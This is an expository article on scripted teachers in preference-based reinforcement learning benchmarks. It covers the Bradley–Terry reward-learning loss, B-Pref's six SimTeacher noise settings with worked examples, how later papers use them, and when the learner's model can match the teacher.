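# Scripted teachers in preference-based reinforcement learning benchmarks

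## What a scripted teacher is and why benchmarks use one

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent, a program that controls something such as a simulated robot, acts step by step in an environment. After each step the environment returns a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total reward. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward, and for many goals this is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where a simple function of the robot's sensor readings will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what was intended. A person who could not write the reward function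 can still watch two attempts and say which is better, and preference-based methods learn the reward from these judgements.

A short program can take the place of the human judge. Most experiments in this field use standard simulated tasks, which come with a hand-written per-step reward. This is the task reward, which papers usually call the "ground truth". The program adds up the task reward over each of two clips and reports which total is larger. Such a program is a scripted teacher (also called a simulated teacher, synthetic teacher or synthetic labeller). The learning algorithm receives only the program's choices, in the same format as a person's, and has no access to the task reward.

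### The training loop

Most later work has kept the loop that Christiano and colleagues described, which runs as follows.

1. The agent acts in the environment, randomly at first, and the algorithm stores what happened.
2. The algorithm cuts segments out of the stored behaviour and pairs them up. A segment is a short run of consecutive states and actions. A human judge sees it as a video clip, one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments.
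3. A teacher labels each pair. The answer can be that one segment is better, that the two are equally good, or that no comparison is possible, in which case the algorithm throws the pair away.
4. The algorithm fits a reward model, a neural network that assigns a reward to every state and action, so that its rewards agree with the labels collected so far.
5. The agent trains on the reward model's output with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Its behaviour changes, and the new behaviour supplies new segments for labelling.

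Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and requested preferences on the pairs of clips where the models' predictions varied most, though they found that this made results worse on some tasks. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps the same loop but first has the agent explore without a teacher, so that the early clips show more than random movement. It also relabels all stored experience each time the reward model is updated, so that old data stays usable.

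The loop does not depend on who answers the comparisons. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the procedure in four phases, which are the same whether the labeller is "human or synthetic".

### From labels to a reward

Write a segment as $\sigma = ((s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_H,a_H))$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $H$ is the number of steps. The partial return of the segment under a reward function $r$ is the plain sum

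$$R(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t).$$

It is called "partial" because it covers only the clip, not the whole episode. Every step counts equally. Christiano and colleagues say that leaving out a discount assumes the human doesn't care when in the clip things happen.

Now let $\hat r_\psi$ be the reward model, with $\psi$ standing for the network's weights, and let $\hat R_\psi(\sigma)$ be the partial return that it assigns to a segment. The learner needs some assumption that connects these sums to a teacher's answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of turning paired comparisons into scores:

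$$P_\psi[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\frac{\exp \hat R_\psi(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R_\psi(\sigma^0)+\exp \hat R_\psi(\sigma^1)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\hat R_\psi(\sigma^0)-\hat R_\psi(\sigma^1)\big)}.$$

The left side is the predicted probability that the teacher picks segment 1 over segment 0, and $\exp$ is the exponential function. The last form shows that this probability depends only on the difference between the two partial returns. It is 50% when the returns are equal, 73% when segment 1 leads by 1, 88% when it leads by 2, and more than 99% when it leads by 5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other.

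A label is a pair of numbers $y=(y(0),y(1))$: $(1,0)$ if segment 0 won, $(0,1)$ if segment 1 won, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie. The learner stores the labelled pairs in a dataset $\mathcal D$ and looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal L(\psi)=-\mathop{\mathbb E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[y(1)\log p+y(0)\log(1-p)\Big],$$

where $p$ is short for $P_\psi[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]$, so that $1-p$ is the predicted probability that segment 0 wins, and $\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}$ is the average over the labelled pairs in the dataset. When the label names a winner, only one of the two terms survives, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the teacher's actual answer. Suppose that segment 1 won. If the model already had it ahead by 2, the loss on this pair is 0.13. If the model had it behind by 2, the loss is 2.13, and the next update pushes the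 rewards along segment 1 up and the rewards along segment 0 down. For a tie, the loss is smallest when the two partial returns are equal.

These labels do not fully determine the reward. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step raises the partial returns of two segments of equal length by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities do not change. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark designed for preference-based learning, compares only segments of equal length. Christiano and colleagues shift the learned rewards to an average of zero because the labels do not determine this constant.

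The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about the teacher that people do not quite satisfy. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the better clip is obvious. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. The formula that Lee and colleagues give for PEBBLE does not include this adjustment.

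### The oracle teacher

The simplest scripted teacher is the oracle teacher, which always prefers the segment with the larger partial return. With $R$ now computed from the task reward, its whole rule is

$$y=(1,0)\ \text{ if } R(\sigma^0)>R(\sigma^1),\quad \text{otherwise } y=(0,1).$$

If clip 0 earns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 from the task reward over three steps, and clip 1 earns 0.7 at every step, the totals are 2.0 and 2.1, so the teacher prefers clip 1. The label would be the same if clip 1's total were 21, because it always gives the correct order of the totals but not the size of the gap. Exact ties are settled by convention. The rule above, which B-Pref uses, gives them to clip 1, whereas the program that Christiano and colleagues used labelled the two clips equal. Ties were fairly common in some Atari games because both clips had earned nothing. B-Pref also includes teachers that make errors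 in predefined ways, all based on the same task reward.

### How the practice began

Preference-based reinforcement learning used synthetic answers before it used deep learning. Christiano and colleagues point out that in 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli drew their "human" feedback from their own statistical model. Christiano's group wanted to improve on this, and their main experiments used people. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, taking 3 to 5 seconds on an average pair. The experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For comparison, the group also used a scripted teacher, a "synthetic oracle" that immediately chose whichever segment had earned more task reward.

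Many of the experiments already relied on the scripted teacher, though. On the simulated robots, the human-labelled result for each task is a single run, while each synthetic result is an average over five. The ablation studies, which removed one component of the algorithm at a time to see what it contributed, used 700 synthetic labels per run for the robots and generally 5,500 for the Atari games. So although the human labels showed that the method could work, the evidence for which components mattered came from the scripted teacher.

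Four years later, Lee and colleagues instead tested PEBBLE mainly with a scripted teacher, on three locomotion tasks and six robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each. They then gave labels themselves to teach a cart to swing its pole with 50 queries, a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and a one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50. The benchmark suites have no reward for these behaviours, so the evidence is videos rather than scores. B-Pref followed in the same year and made the scripted teacher part of a public benchmark with released code. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) calls labels from an oracle reward function the standard approach, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *PrefCLM* that most existing work in the field has adopted a scripted teacher.

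### The reasons for it

Lee and colleagues use a scripted teacher in B-Pref, though they write that real human input would be ideal. They call human input "prohibitive" because researchers cannot evaluate candidate algorithms quickly with it.

The main obstacle to using human teachers in a benchmark is repetition, rather than the price of any one experiment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing. The B-Pref results are averages over ten runs, and Lee and colleagues used a budget of 2,000 queries on the four-legged robot, so testing one method on that task takes 20,000 labels. At 3 to 5 seconds per label, a person would need 17 to 28 hours of steady watching, and each additional method or task would add more.

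Researchers also can't collect the labels once and share them, at least while the agent is still gathering its own experience, because each algorithm produces its own behaviour and needs labels on that behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the labels at the start of training, with poor results. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley forever. People would have to be available throughout every run, whereas a program can provide labels immediately.

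Human labellers also add variation unrelated to the algorithm under test. In the 2017 experiments, progress on one robot task was irregular because a contractor had departed from the usual labelling schedule, and on two others an author did the labelling for lack of time. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) gathered human labels on a large scale for *Uni-RLHF* and warn that the experimental set-up and the number of annotators can change the final performance considerably. A scripted teacher gives the same answer to the same pair in every laboratory or, if it is noisy, makes errors at a rate the researcher sets.

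Scripted teachers also make trained agents easier to score, because researchers can measure how much of the known reward an agent earns. When a person provides the labels, nobody has access to the reward function in the person's head, and Christiano and colleagues saw no alternative to watching the agent and judging by eye. B-Pref reports a normalised return, which is the average task reward that the preference-trained agent earns divided by the average that an agent earns when it trains on the task reward directly. A value of 1 means that the two agents earn the same average reward.

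Wang and colleagues accept these reasons only for controlled experiments. A scripted teacher needs a hand-written reward, and people wanted preference-based learning because such rewards are hard to write. A scripted teacher therefore cannot exist for the tasks where preference-based learning would be most useful.

### Three kinds of test

Published tests use scripted labels alone, scripted labels plus a small human study, or datasets labelled by people.

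B-Pref, which has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, uses only scripted teachers. So does *DERAIL*, a suite of deliberately tiny tasks that Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) designed to be fast, reliable and able to isolate a failure, like unit tests in software engineering. They trained their preference learner on comparisons from the task reward and gave the other algorithms expert demonstrations. One task is a path with ten forks, where any wrong turn leads to a dead end. The preference learner did worse on it than the algorithms that copy an expert, probably because it has to stumble on the right path before any comparison can favour that path. A perfect teacher is useful in a test like this because it rules out wrong labels as the cause of a failure.

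PEBBLE is typical in using scripted labels and adding a small human study. The 2017 experiments also use both scripted and human labels, but with far more human labels, which cover the same tasks as the scripted ones.

Human-labelled datasets became practical with offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of behaviour and never acts during training. People can label the segments once because they stay the same for every algorithm. For *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) collected human labels on existing offline datasets of maze navigation, locomotion and robot-arm manipulation, and trained three kinds of reward model on the same labels. They ran scripted teachers as a separate, secondary test. However, Yuan and colleagues list a 2023 offline study by Shin and others among those that rely mainly on scripted teachers.

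Uni-RLHF relies mainly on human labels, though it is often mistaken for a synthetic benchmark. Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 crowd workers, aged 18 to 45 and without experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, to label segments. Each worker received written instructions and five examples with an expert's analysis, and the researchers discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on a small set that experts had also labelled. In a pilot on a simulated driving task, this procedure brought agreement with the experts to 98%. The resulting datasets cover 30 tasks and more than 15 million steps. The results also include scripted labels (ST), but only as a comparison for the crowd-sourced ones (CS). Yuan and colleagues concentrate on the crowd-sourced labels because "they best match the realistic problem setting". The confusion may come partly from the term "Oracle", which in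 B-Pref means the noiseless scripted teacher but in the main Uni-RLHF results means an agent trained directly on the task reward, without preference labels.

| Test | Who made the main labels | What the scripted labels are for | Agent's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freire and colleagues, DERAIL | a program | all preference labels | its own |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | a program, exact or noisy | all preference labels | its own |
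| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | a program | all scored comparisons; the authors taught the new behaviours | its own |
| Christiano and colleagues | contractors, sometimes an author | comparison and ablation studies | its own |
| Kim and colleagues, Preference Transformer | people | a second test | fixed record |
| Yuan and colleagues, Uni-RLHF | about 100 crowd workers | comparison arm | fixed record |

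The learner assumes that a teacher's answers depend on the total of a per-step reward over each clip, and the oracle teacher computes its answers from exactly such a total. People may judge differently. They might mark down a fast run for one bad stumble, or let the opening of a clip affect how they judge the rest, and Kim and colleagues designed their reward model on the suspicion that people do both. The oracle teacher does neither, so when it supplies the labels, a learner with a wrong idea of human judgement can still earn a full score.

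## How the B-Pref teacher turns reward into labels

Lee and colleagues wrote B-Pref's teacher, a program called SimTeacher, to imitate human failings such as misclicking, forgetting the start of a clip and being unable to choose. Its settings can add errors and non-answers to the oracle teacher's rule.

SimTeacher takes a pair of segments and five numbers: a skip threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, a tie threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the rationality constant $\beta$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a mistake probability $\epsilon$. It returns either a label or nothing.

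### From two totals to one label

The program works through four steps, using the partial return $R(\sigma)$ under the task reward.

1. If the larger of the two partial returns is below $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the program returns no label and the learner discards the pair.
2. If the two partial returns differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the program returns a tie, $(0.5, 0.5)$.
3. Otherwise the program draws a winner at random, with the probability given below.
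4. With probability $\epsilon$, the program swaps winner and loser before it returns the label.

The probability in step 3 is the Bradley–Terry model with two additions. Let

$$R_\gamma(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

be a partial return in which later steps count more. Then

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0;\beta,\gamma]=\frac{\exp\big(\beta R_\gamma(\sigma^1)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta R_\gamma(\sigma^0)\big)+\exp\big(\beta R_\gamma(\sigma^1)\big)}.$$

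The constant $\beta$ multiplies the difference between the two scores. If segment 1 scores one point higher, the teacher prefers it 50% of the time at $\beta=0$, 62% at $\beta=0.5$, 73% at $\beta=1$ and more than 99% at $\beta=5$. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the teacher always prefers the segment with the higher score.

Because $\beta$ multiplies the reward, the teacher's noise depends on the reward's scale. If one task's rewards are ten times larger than another's, its reward gaps are also ten times larger, and a teacher with the same $\beta$ makes far fewer errors on it. Lee and colleagues adjust the skip and tie thresholds for differences in reward scale between their environments, but they leave $\beta$ at 1 on every task, so their noisy teacher is noisier on some tasks than on others.

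The discount $\gamma$ makes the teacher give less weight to earlier steps in a clip. The last step has weight 1, the step before it has weight $\gamma$, and so on back to the start. At $\gamma=0.9$ and 50 steps, the first step has a weight of about 0.006 and the second half of the clip carries 93% of the total weight. The agent's own training uses a separate discount (0.99 in B-Pref), which gives less weight to rewards further in the future.

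The order of the steps affects how settings combine. Steps 1 and 2 use the plain sum even when $\gamma$ is below 1, so a short-sighted teacher still judges ties on the whole clip. The flip in step 4 applies only to pairs with a winner, so it never turns a tie into a preference.

The printed algorithm also leaves some edge cases open. When two segments have equal totals, the formula gives 50% however large $\beta$ is, but the oracle rule prefers segment 1. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues labelled such pairs as ties when they tested the oracle teacher against a crowd in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). A skip threshold of 0 has no effect if totals can't be negative, but if they can, step 1, taken literally, would discard every pair in which both totals are below zero.

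### The six settings

Lee and colleagues evaluate algorithms with six versions of SimTeacher. Oracle is the noiseless baseline, and each of the other five changes one thing about it, so any difference in the results comes from that change.

| Setting | Change from Oracle | Human habit it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none ($\beta\to\infty$, $\gamma=1$, $\epsilon=0$, both thresholds 0) | none: a perfectly rational judge |
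| Stoc | $\beta=1$ | noisy preferences |
| Mistake | $\epsilon=0.1$ | accidental errors in answering |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}>0$ | refusing to compare two clips when neither shows the desired behaviour |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}>0$ | calling two similarly good clips equal |
| Myopic | $\gamma=0.9$ | remembering the end of a clip best |

The appendix of B-Pref gives $\epsilon=0$ for the Mistake teacher, which would make it identical to Oracle. This is a misprint. The main text gives 0.1, as do the instructions Lee and colleagues published with their code. Those instructions call the Stoc teacher "Noisy" and use $\beta=-1$ as a code for a teacher with no randomness, not one with reversed preferences.

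Lee and colleagues also describe Skip imprecisely when they discuss their results in the main text, saying that it skips queries with similar behaviours. The rule discards a pair when both clips earn little reward, whether or not the behaviours are similar.

Lee and colleagues suggest combining the settings to build more complex teachers, but they do not do so in their own tests. With $\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, a segment that leads by one point wins 68% of the time, because the flip turns more of its wins into losses than losses into wins.

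### Why the thresholds move

A threshold of, say, two points could be large in one environment and negligible in another. Lee and colleagues therefore compute the threshold for Skip and Equal from the agent's current performance:

$$\delta_{\text{adapt}}=\frac{H}{T}\times R_{\text{avg}}(\pi_t)\times\epsilon_{\text{adapt}}.$$

Here $H$ is the segment length, $T$ is the episode length, $R_{\text{avg}}(\pi_t)$ is the average return per episode of the current policy $\pi_t$, and $\epsilon_{\text{adapt}}$ is a constant between 0 and 1, which is 0.1 in all experiments. The product $\frac{H}{T} R_{\text{avg}}(\pi_t)$ is the reward that the current policy earns in an average segment, and the threshold is a tenth of that.

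The Equal teacher's threshold rises as the agent improves. The locomotion tasks have episodes of 1,000 steps and B-Pref cuts them into 50-step clips, so the threshold is 0.5 when the average return is 100 and 4.5 when it is 900. Early in training, the teacher would pick a winner between two clips whose totals differ by 3 points, but late in training it would label them a tie. Scaling the threshold is sensible because a fixed threshold of 4.5 would turn most pairs into ties when an average clip earns 5 points, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 would hardly ever apply when an average clip earns 45.

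Skip's threshold rises as the agent improves. The algorithm draws clips from everything the agent has done so far, so Skip can discard a pair of early clips that it would have accepted at the time. But it discards a pair only if both clips earn less than a tenth of the current average, so it should rarely discard recent clips of an agent that performs steadily.

### One pair of clips under every setting

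Suppose the teacher compares two five-step segments. Segment A's rewards fall (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) and total 10, while segment B's mostly rise (0, 1, 2, 3, 3) and total 9. If episodes last 100 steps and the agent's average return is 300, an average five-step segment earns 15 points and the adaptive threshold is $(5/100)\times 300\times 0.1=1.5$.

**Oracle** compares 10 with 9 and picks A every time.

**Stoc** picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.73$. If the algorithm asked about the same pair a hundred times, B would win about 27 times.

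**Mistake** flips Oracle's answer one time in ten, so it returns A nine times in ten. It is more reliable than Stoc for this pair, but Stoc is more reliable when the gap exceeds about 2.2 points. If A led by 5 points, Stoc would pick B less than 1% of the time, while Mistake would still pick B 10% of the time. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper that uses both teachers, likewise describes a stochastic teacher as noisy on close comparisons and a mistaken one as corrupting easy and hard comparisons alike.

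**Myopic** multiplies the five rewards by 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. For A this gives

$$4(0.656)+3(0.729)+2(0.81)+1(0.9)+0=7.33,$$

and for B

$$0+1(0.729)+2(0.81)+3(0.9)+3=8.05.$$

The teacher picks B. It has no randomness, so collecting more labels on this pair will not correct the answer. At any $\gamma$ above about 0.946, it would still pick A.

**Equal** returns a tie because the totals differ by 1, which is less than the threshold of 1.5. If the agent's average return were below 200, the threshold would be below 1 and the teacher would pick A.

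**Skip** keeps the pair because the larger total, 10, is above the threshold of 1.5, and it picks A, as Oracle does. It would discard this pair only if the agent's average return were above 2,000.

### How well the settings match people

B-Pref justifies each setting with a plausible human habit, such as that a person "may remember and focus more on" the end of a clip. For the general claim that people are irrational in many ways, it cites a handbook of cognitive science and a 2021 paper by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan on irrational demonstrators. Lee and colleagues did not collect human labels to measure how strongly people discount the start of a clip or how often they hit the wrong key. They write that each teacher on its own may not exactly model real human behaviour.

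The values 1, 0.9 and 0.1 are best read as round numbers for a stress test. The Mistake teacher errs as often as a person who answers at random 20% of the time. Christiano and colleagues designed their learner for half that rate of random answers, 10%.

Li, Kethireddy and Das raise a second doubt in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where they argue that human errors depend on the clips. A person is more likely to choose wrongly when two clips are almost identical, or when they overlook a small but important object, such as a barely visible ball. The Mistake teacher errs at the same rate on every pair. Li and colleagues also object to the Equal rule, because an untrained annotator may not notice that two clips are alike and will answer inconsistently where the program records a tie.

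An alternative is a function $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ that gives the probability of a flipped label for each pair of trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If $N$ is a constant, the result is the Mistake teacher. In one version, $N$ is the smaller of 1 and the inverse of the squared distance between the two trajectories, so near-identical trajectories almost always get the wrong label. Another version flips the labels of the pairs the reward model is least certain about. A third makes errors depend on the difference in joint torque between the two trajectories, on the theory that large torques make a movement look unstable.

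These proposals are more detailed than B-Pref's, but they too start from intuitions about people. Li and colleagues found that labels from language models have similar characteristics to feature-dependent noise. This supports the idea for one kind of automatic annotator but leaves open how well it describes humans. Automatic annotators can also have error rates well above 10%. *TREND* (2025), a method for learning robot tasks from unreliable labels, reports error rates of up to 40% in preferences from vision-language models, which judge the clips from images.

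### Tasks, clips and budgets

B-Pref applies the six teachers to four tasks. Walker-walk, with a two-legged figure, and Quadruped-walk, with a four-legged robot, come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of movement tasks for simulated bodies. Button Press and Sweep Into come from Meta-world, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm.

In all four, the agent receives readings from its own body and the objects around it, with no camera images, and the task reward is dense, meaning it signals progress at almost every step. Lee and colleagues chose this setup to keep the difficulties of vision and exploration out of the results, and they list images and sparse rewards among the topics B-Pref does not explore in depth. Dense rewards also suit a teacher that adds up the reward in each clip. If the reward arrived only on success, most pairs of short clips would both total zero, and the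 teacher would have no difference on which to base a preference.

For PEBBLE, the main algorithm in the benchmark, the settings are as follows.

| Tasks | Segment length | New labels every | Total labels per run | Labels per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 steps | 20,000 steps | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | 50, 100 or 200 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 steps | 30,000 steps | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | 50, 100 or 200 |
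| Button Press, Sweep Into | 25 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 or 20,000 | 50 or 100 |

The walking tasks have ten labelling sessions each, and the robot-arm tasks have 200. Lee and colleagues also test PrefPPO, their re-implementation of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method with PPO, a newer training algorithm. PEBBLE starts with 10,000 steps of label-free exploration and PrefPPO with 32,000. Both methods then choose pairs by disagreement among the reward models.

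The choice of pairs affects how often each SimTeacher rule applies. On Quadruped-walk with 2,000 labels, Lee and colleagues found that the Equal teacher gave more ties to methods that chose uncertain pairs than to methods that chose pairs at random or for variety. The effect of a teacher's error rate or threshold therefore depends on the algorithm that chooses the pairs. With the Stoc teacher, an algorithm that chooses pairs with similar rewards will also collect more wrong labels.

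### Which teachers later papers use

Most researchers who use scripted teachers leave out the irrational settings. Metcalf and colleagues compared the oracle teacher with human labels because it is the most common teacher in the field, and they cite five papers from 2017 to 2022 as examples, including the original PEBBLE paper. Wang and colleagues mention B-Pref's errors only as a way to make the feedback more realistic.

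Researchers who want noisy labels have mostly used the Mistake teacher. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which presents an algorithm for filtering out suspected wrong labels, uses only this teacher from B-Pref's set. Cheng and colleagues chose it because Lee and colleagues had found it especially harmful, and they expected a method that copes with the hardest case to adapt easily to simpler ones. Their teacher sums the reward as Oracle does, then flips each label with probability $\epsilon$, an adjustable error rate that they raise to 30% in one of their tests.

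Papers from 2025 and 2026 follow the same practice, with more variety. *Residual Reward Models* tests against a scripted teacher that follows the true reward, then against Stoc and against Mistake at 10% and 15%. Li and colleagues corrupt 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of a noiseless teacher's labels and compare their own kinds of noise with uniform flips. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest use of B-Pref's settings. It groups simulated users with similar tastes and trains one policy for each group. The users mark single clips as good or bad instead of comparing two. The paper adapts all five irrational settings to this format, and its version of Skip drops labels at random, regardless of the clip's reward.

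These papers are too few to give a rate for the whole field, but they agree with Metcalf and colleagues that the usual starting point is a noiseless comparison of reward totals. Mistake is the usual addition, and Stoc is less common. Myopic, Skip and Equal appear only in the work on groups of users.

Even the noiseless rule varies between papers, and two scripted teachers that both use a discount can prefer different clips. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers tasks with several rewards, uses a teacher that multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, counting from zero. The earliest steps therefore count most, the reverse of Myopic. With a discount of 0.9, segment A from the example above would score 9.05 and segment B 6.68, so this teacher would pick A where Myopic picks B. Li and colleagues also define the true return of a trajectory with a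 discount that favours early steps.

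## Where the teacher's rule matches the learner's assumption

The formula inside every B-Pref teacher is almost the formula that the learner fits. Write $\Lambda(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the logistic function. Before any skips, ties or flips, the teacher prefers segment 1 with probability

$$\Lambda\big(\beta\,[R_\gamma(\sigma^1)-R_\gamma(\sigma^0)]\big),$$

and the learner predicts

$$\Lambda\big(\hat R_\psi(\sigma^1)-\hat R_\psi(\sigma^0)\big).$$

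The learner's formula has no $\beta$ and no discount, and it replaces the task reward $r$ with a reward model $\hat r_\psi$, which can be any function of state and action that the network can represent. Lee and colleagues note that fitting this formula assumes a noisy Bradley–Terry teacher. They warn that this could lead to poor inference, since their learners get no information about the type or degree of the teacher's irrationality.

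The learner's family of models contains a teacher if some reward $\hat r$ makes the learner's formula equal the teacher's for every pair of segments. For this to happen, the teacher's score for a segment must be an unweighted sum of per-step rewards, and the chance that the teacher prefers a segment must be a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Most of B-Pref's settings change the logistic function, and only Myopic changes how segments are scored.

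| Teacher | Does the learner's family contain it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Stoc | Yes, if the reward model's output range is wide enough | The best fit is the task reward plus a constant |
| Oracle | Only as a limit | The fitted reward grows until something stops it |
| Mistake | No, because the error rate never falls below 10% | The likelier label of every pair is still the right one |
| Equal | No, because small differences all count as zero | Labels are softer near zero difference |
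| Skip | Same as Oracle on the pairs that remain | The learner gets no labels on pairs of poor clips |
| Myopic | No, because a step's weight depends on its position | Some labels fit no per-step reward |

### Stoc: an exact match

Stoc has $\beta=1$ and no discount, so setting $\hat r=r$ makes the formulas identical. Training also favours this solution. Suppose that the teacher picks segment 1 with probability $q$ and the model predicts $p$. The expected loss on the pair is

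$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p=q$. No reward can do better on average than one that reproduces the teacher's probability on every pair, and the task reward does so. When the totals differ by 1, $q$ is 0.73 and the expected loss is 0.58. That remainder is the teacher's own randomness, and no model can reduce it.

Another reward $\hat r$ fits as well as $r$ only if it gives every pair the same difference in total reward between its two segments. Then $d=\hat r-r$ must add up to the same total over every segment of $H$ steps. Moving a segment forward by one step drops one value of $d$ and adds another, so the two values must be equal, and $d$ must repeat every $H$ steps along any path. If the agent can always come to rest within $H$ steps and stay there, $d$ must be constant.

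Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a stronger result for comparisons between segments of any length. Unlimited answers to such comparisons from a Bradley–Terry teacher determine the reward of every transition that can occur, with no free constant. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

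The free constant does harm in some tasks but not others. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call a preference model identifiable if unlimited labels from it are always enough to infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the original. The summed-reward model is not identifiable when episodes can end at different times. For example, if an agent in a grid world receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever, yet both rewards produce the same preferences. In Knox and colleagues' grid-world experiments, the summed-reward learner performed catastrophically without a special fix. B-Pref avoids the problem because its episodes have a fixed length, so a constant adds the same amount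 to every policy's return.

The learner's model can also match a teacher with a different finite $\beta$, by setting $\hat r=\beta r$. Knox and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of their learner for this reason. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so the learner does not need a separate estimate of the teacher's noise. This argument assumes that the reward model can output numbers of any size, but the outputs of B-Pref's reward model are bounded.

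### The same β makes different amounts of noise

B-Pref's reward model ends in a tanh function, which keeps each per-step reward between −1 and 1, so any two per-step rewards differ by less than 2. Whether the teacher's reward fits depends on the range of the task rewards, and *Residual Reward Models* gives their formulas.

- **Walker-walk** multiplies a posture score by a speed term, and neither exceeds 1.
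- **Quadruped-walk** multiplies uprightness by a speed term, again with a maximum of 1.
- **Button Press** gives up to 2 points for bringing the gripper to the button. Once the gripper is close, pressing the button earns up to 8 more.
- **Sweep Into** gives up to 4 points while the puck is away from its target, then jumps to 10.

So the walking tasks pay at most 1 per step and the robot-arm tasks at most 10. With clips of 50 and 25 steps, the largest possible totals are 50 and 250. Now suppose that one clip is better than another at every step by some fixed share of the maximum reward. The Stoc teacher picks the worse clip at these rates:

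| Advantage per step, as a share of the maximum reward | Wrong label, walking tasks | Wrong label, robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 8% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 8% | about 1 in 270,000 |
| 10% | 0.7% | practically never |

By this measure, a teacher with $\beta=1$ on the arm tasks is as precise as one with $\beta=5$ on the walking tasks. Noise also varies within a task. The reward cannot exceed 2 until the gripper gets close to the button, so early clips differ less in reward and the teacher makes mistakes on them more often.

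Differences in Stoc results across tasks therefore depend on both how well an algorithm copes with noise and how much noise it received. Dividing $\beta$ by the agent's average return, which already sets the Skip and Equal thresholds, would make the noise more comparable.

The match is also exact only when the teacher's reward fits within the learner's tanh bound. On the walking tasks, the reward spans 1 point and fits after a shift, even when scaled by any $\beta$ below 2. On the arm tasks, it can span 10 points, which does not fit. The learner could shrink the reward to a fifth of its size and still put every pair in the right order, but it would then predict a 62% win rate for a pair where the teacher's real rate is 92%. The best bounded fit has to trade accuracy on close pairs against accuracy on distant ones, so the learner's model is slightly misspecified even for Stoc once the arm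 succeeds.

### Oracle: the noiseless limit

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim and colleagues call the oracle teacher a special case of the standard learner's model, because the model becomes deterministic as $\beta$ goes to infinity. No finite reward reaches this limit. If a reward model orders every labelled pair correctly and gives one winner a lead of 2, the loss on that pair is 0.13. Doubling every reward makes the lead 4 and the loss 0.018, and doubling again brings the loss to 0.0003. Scaling up such a model's rewards always lowers the loss, so the rewards grow until training stops or the network hits a bound.

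With B-Pref's tanh, the total learned rewards of two 50-step clips can differ by at most 100. Lee and colleagues plotted the learned and task rewards over time and found them "reasonably well-aligned" despite the difference in scale.

A perfect teacher can also give less information than a noisy one. With Stoc, how often one clip beats another shows how much better it is, but with Oracle the better clip always wins. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of preference, whereas comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise also reveal the sizes of the differences.

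Knox and colleagues give an example with one-step clips in which the lost information matters. An agent can choose a safe action worth 0, or a gamble that wins some amount half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The agent should gamble if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, the oracle teacher ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so a learner that fits its labels perfectly may still choose the wrong action.

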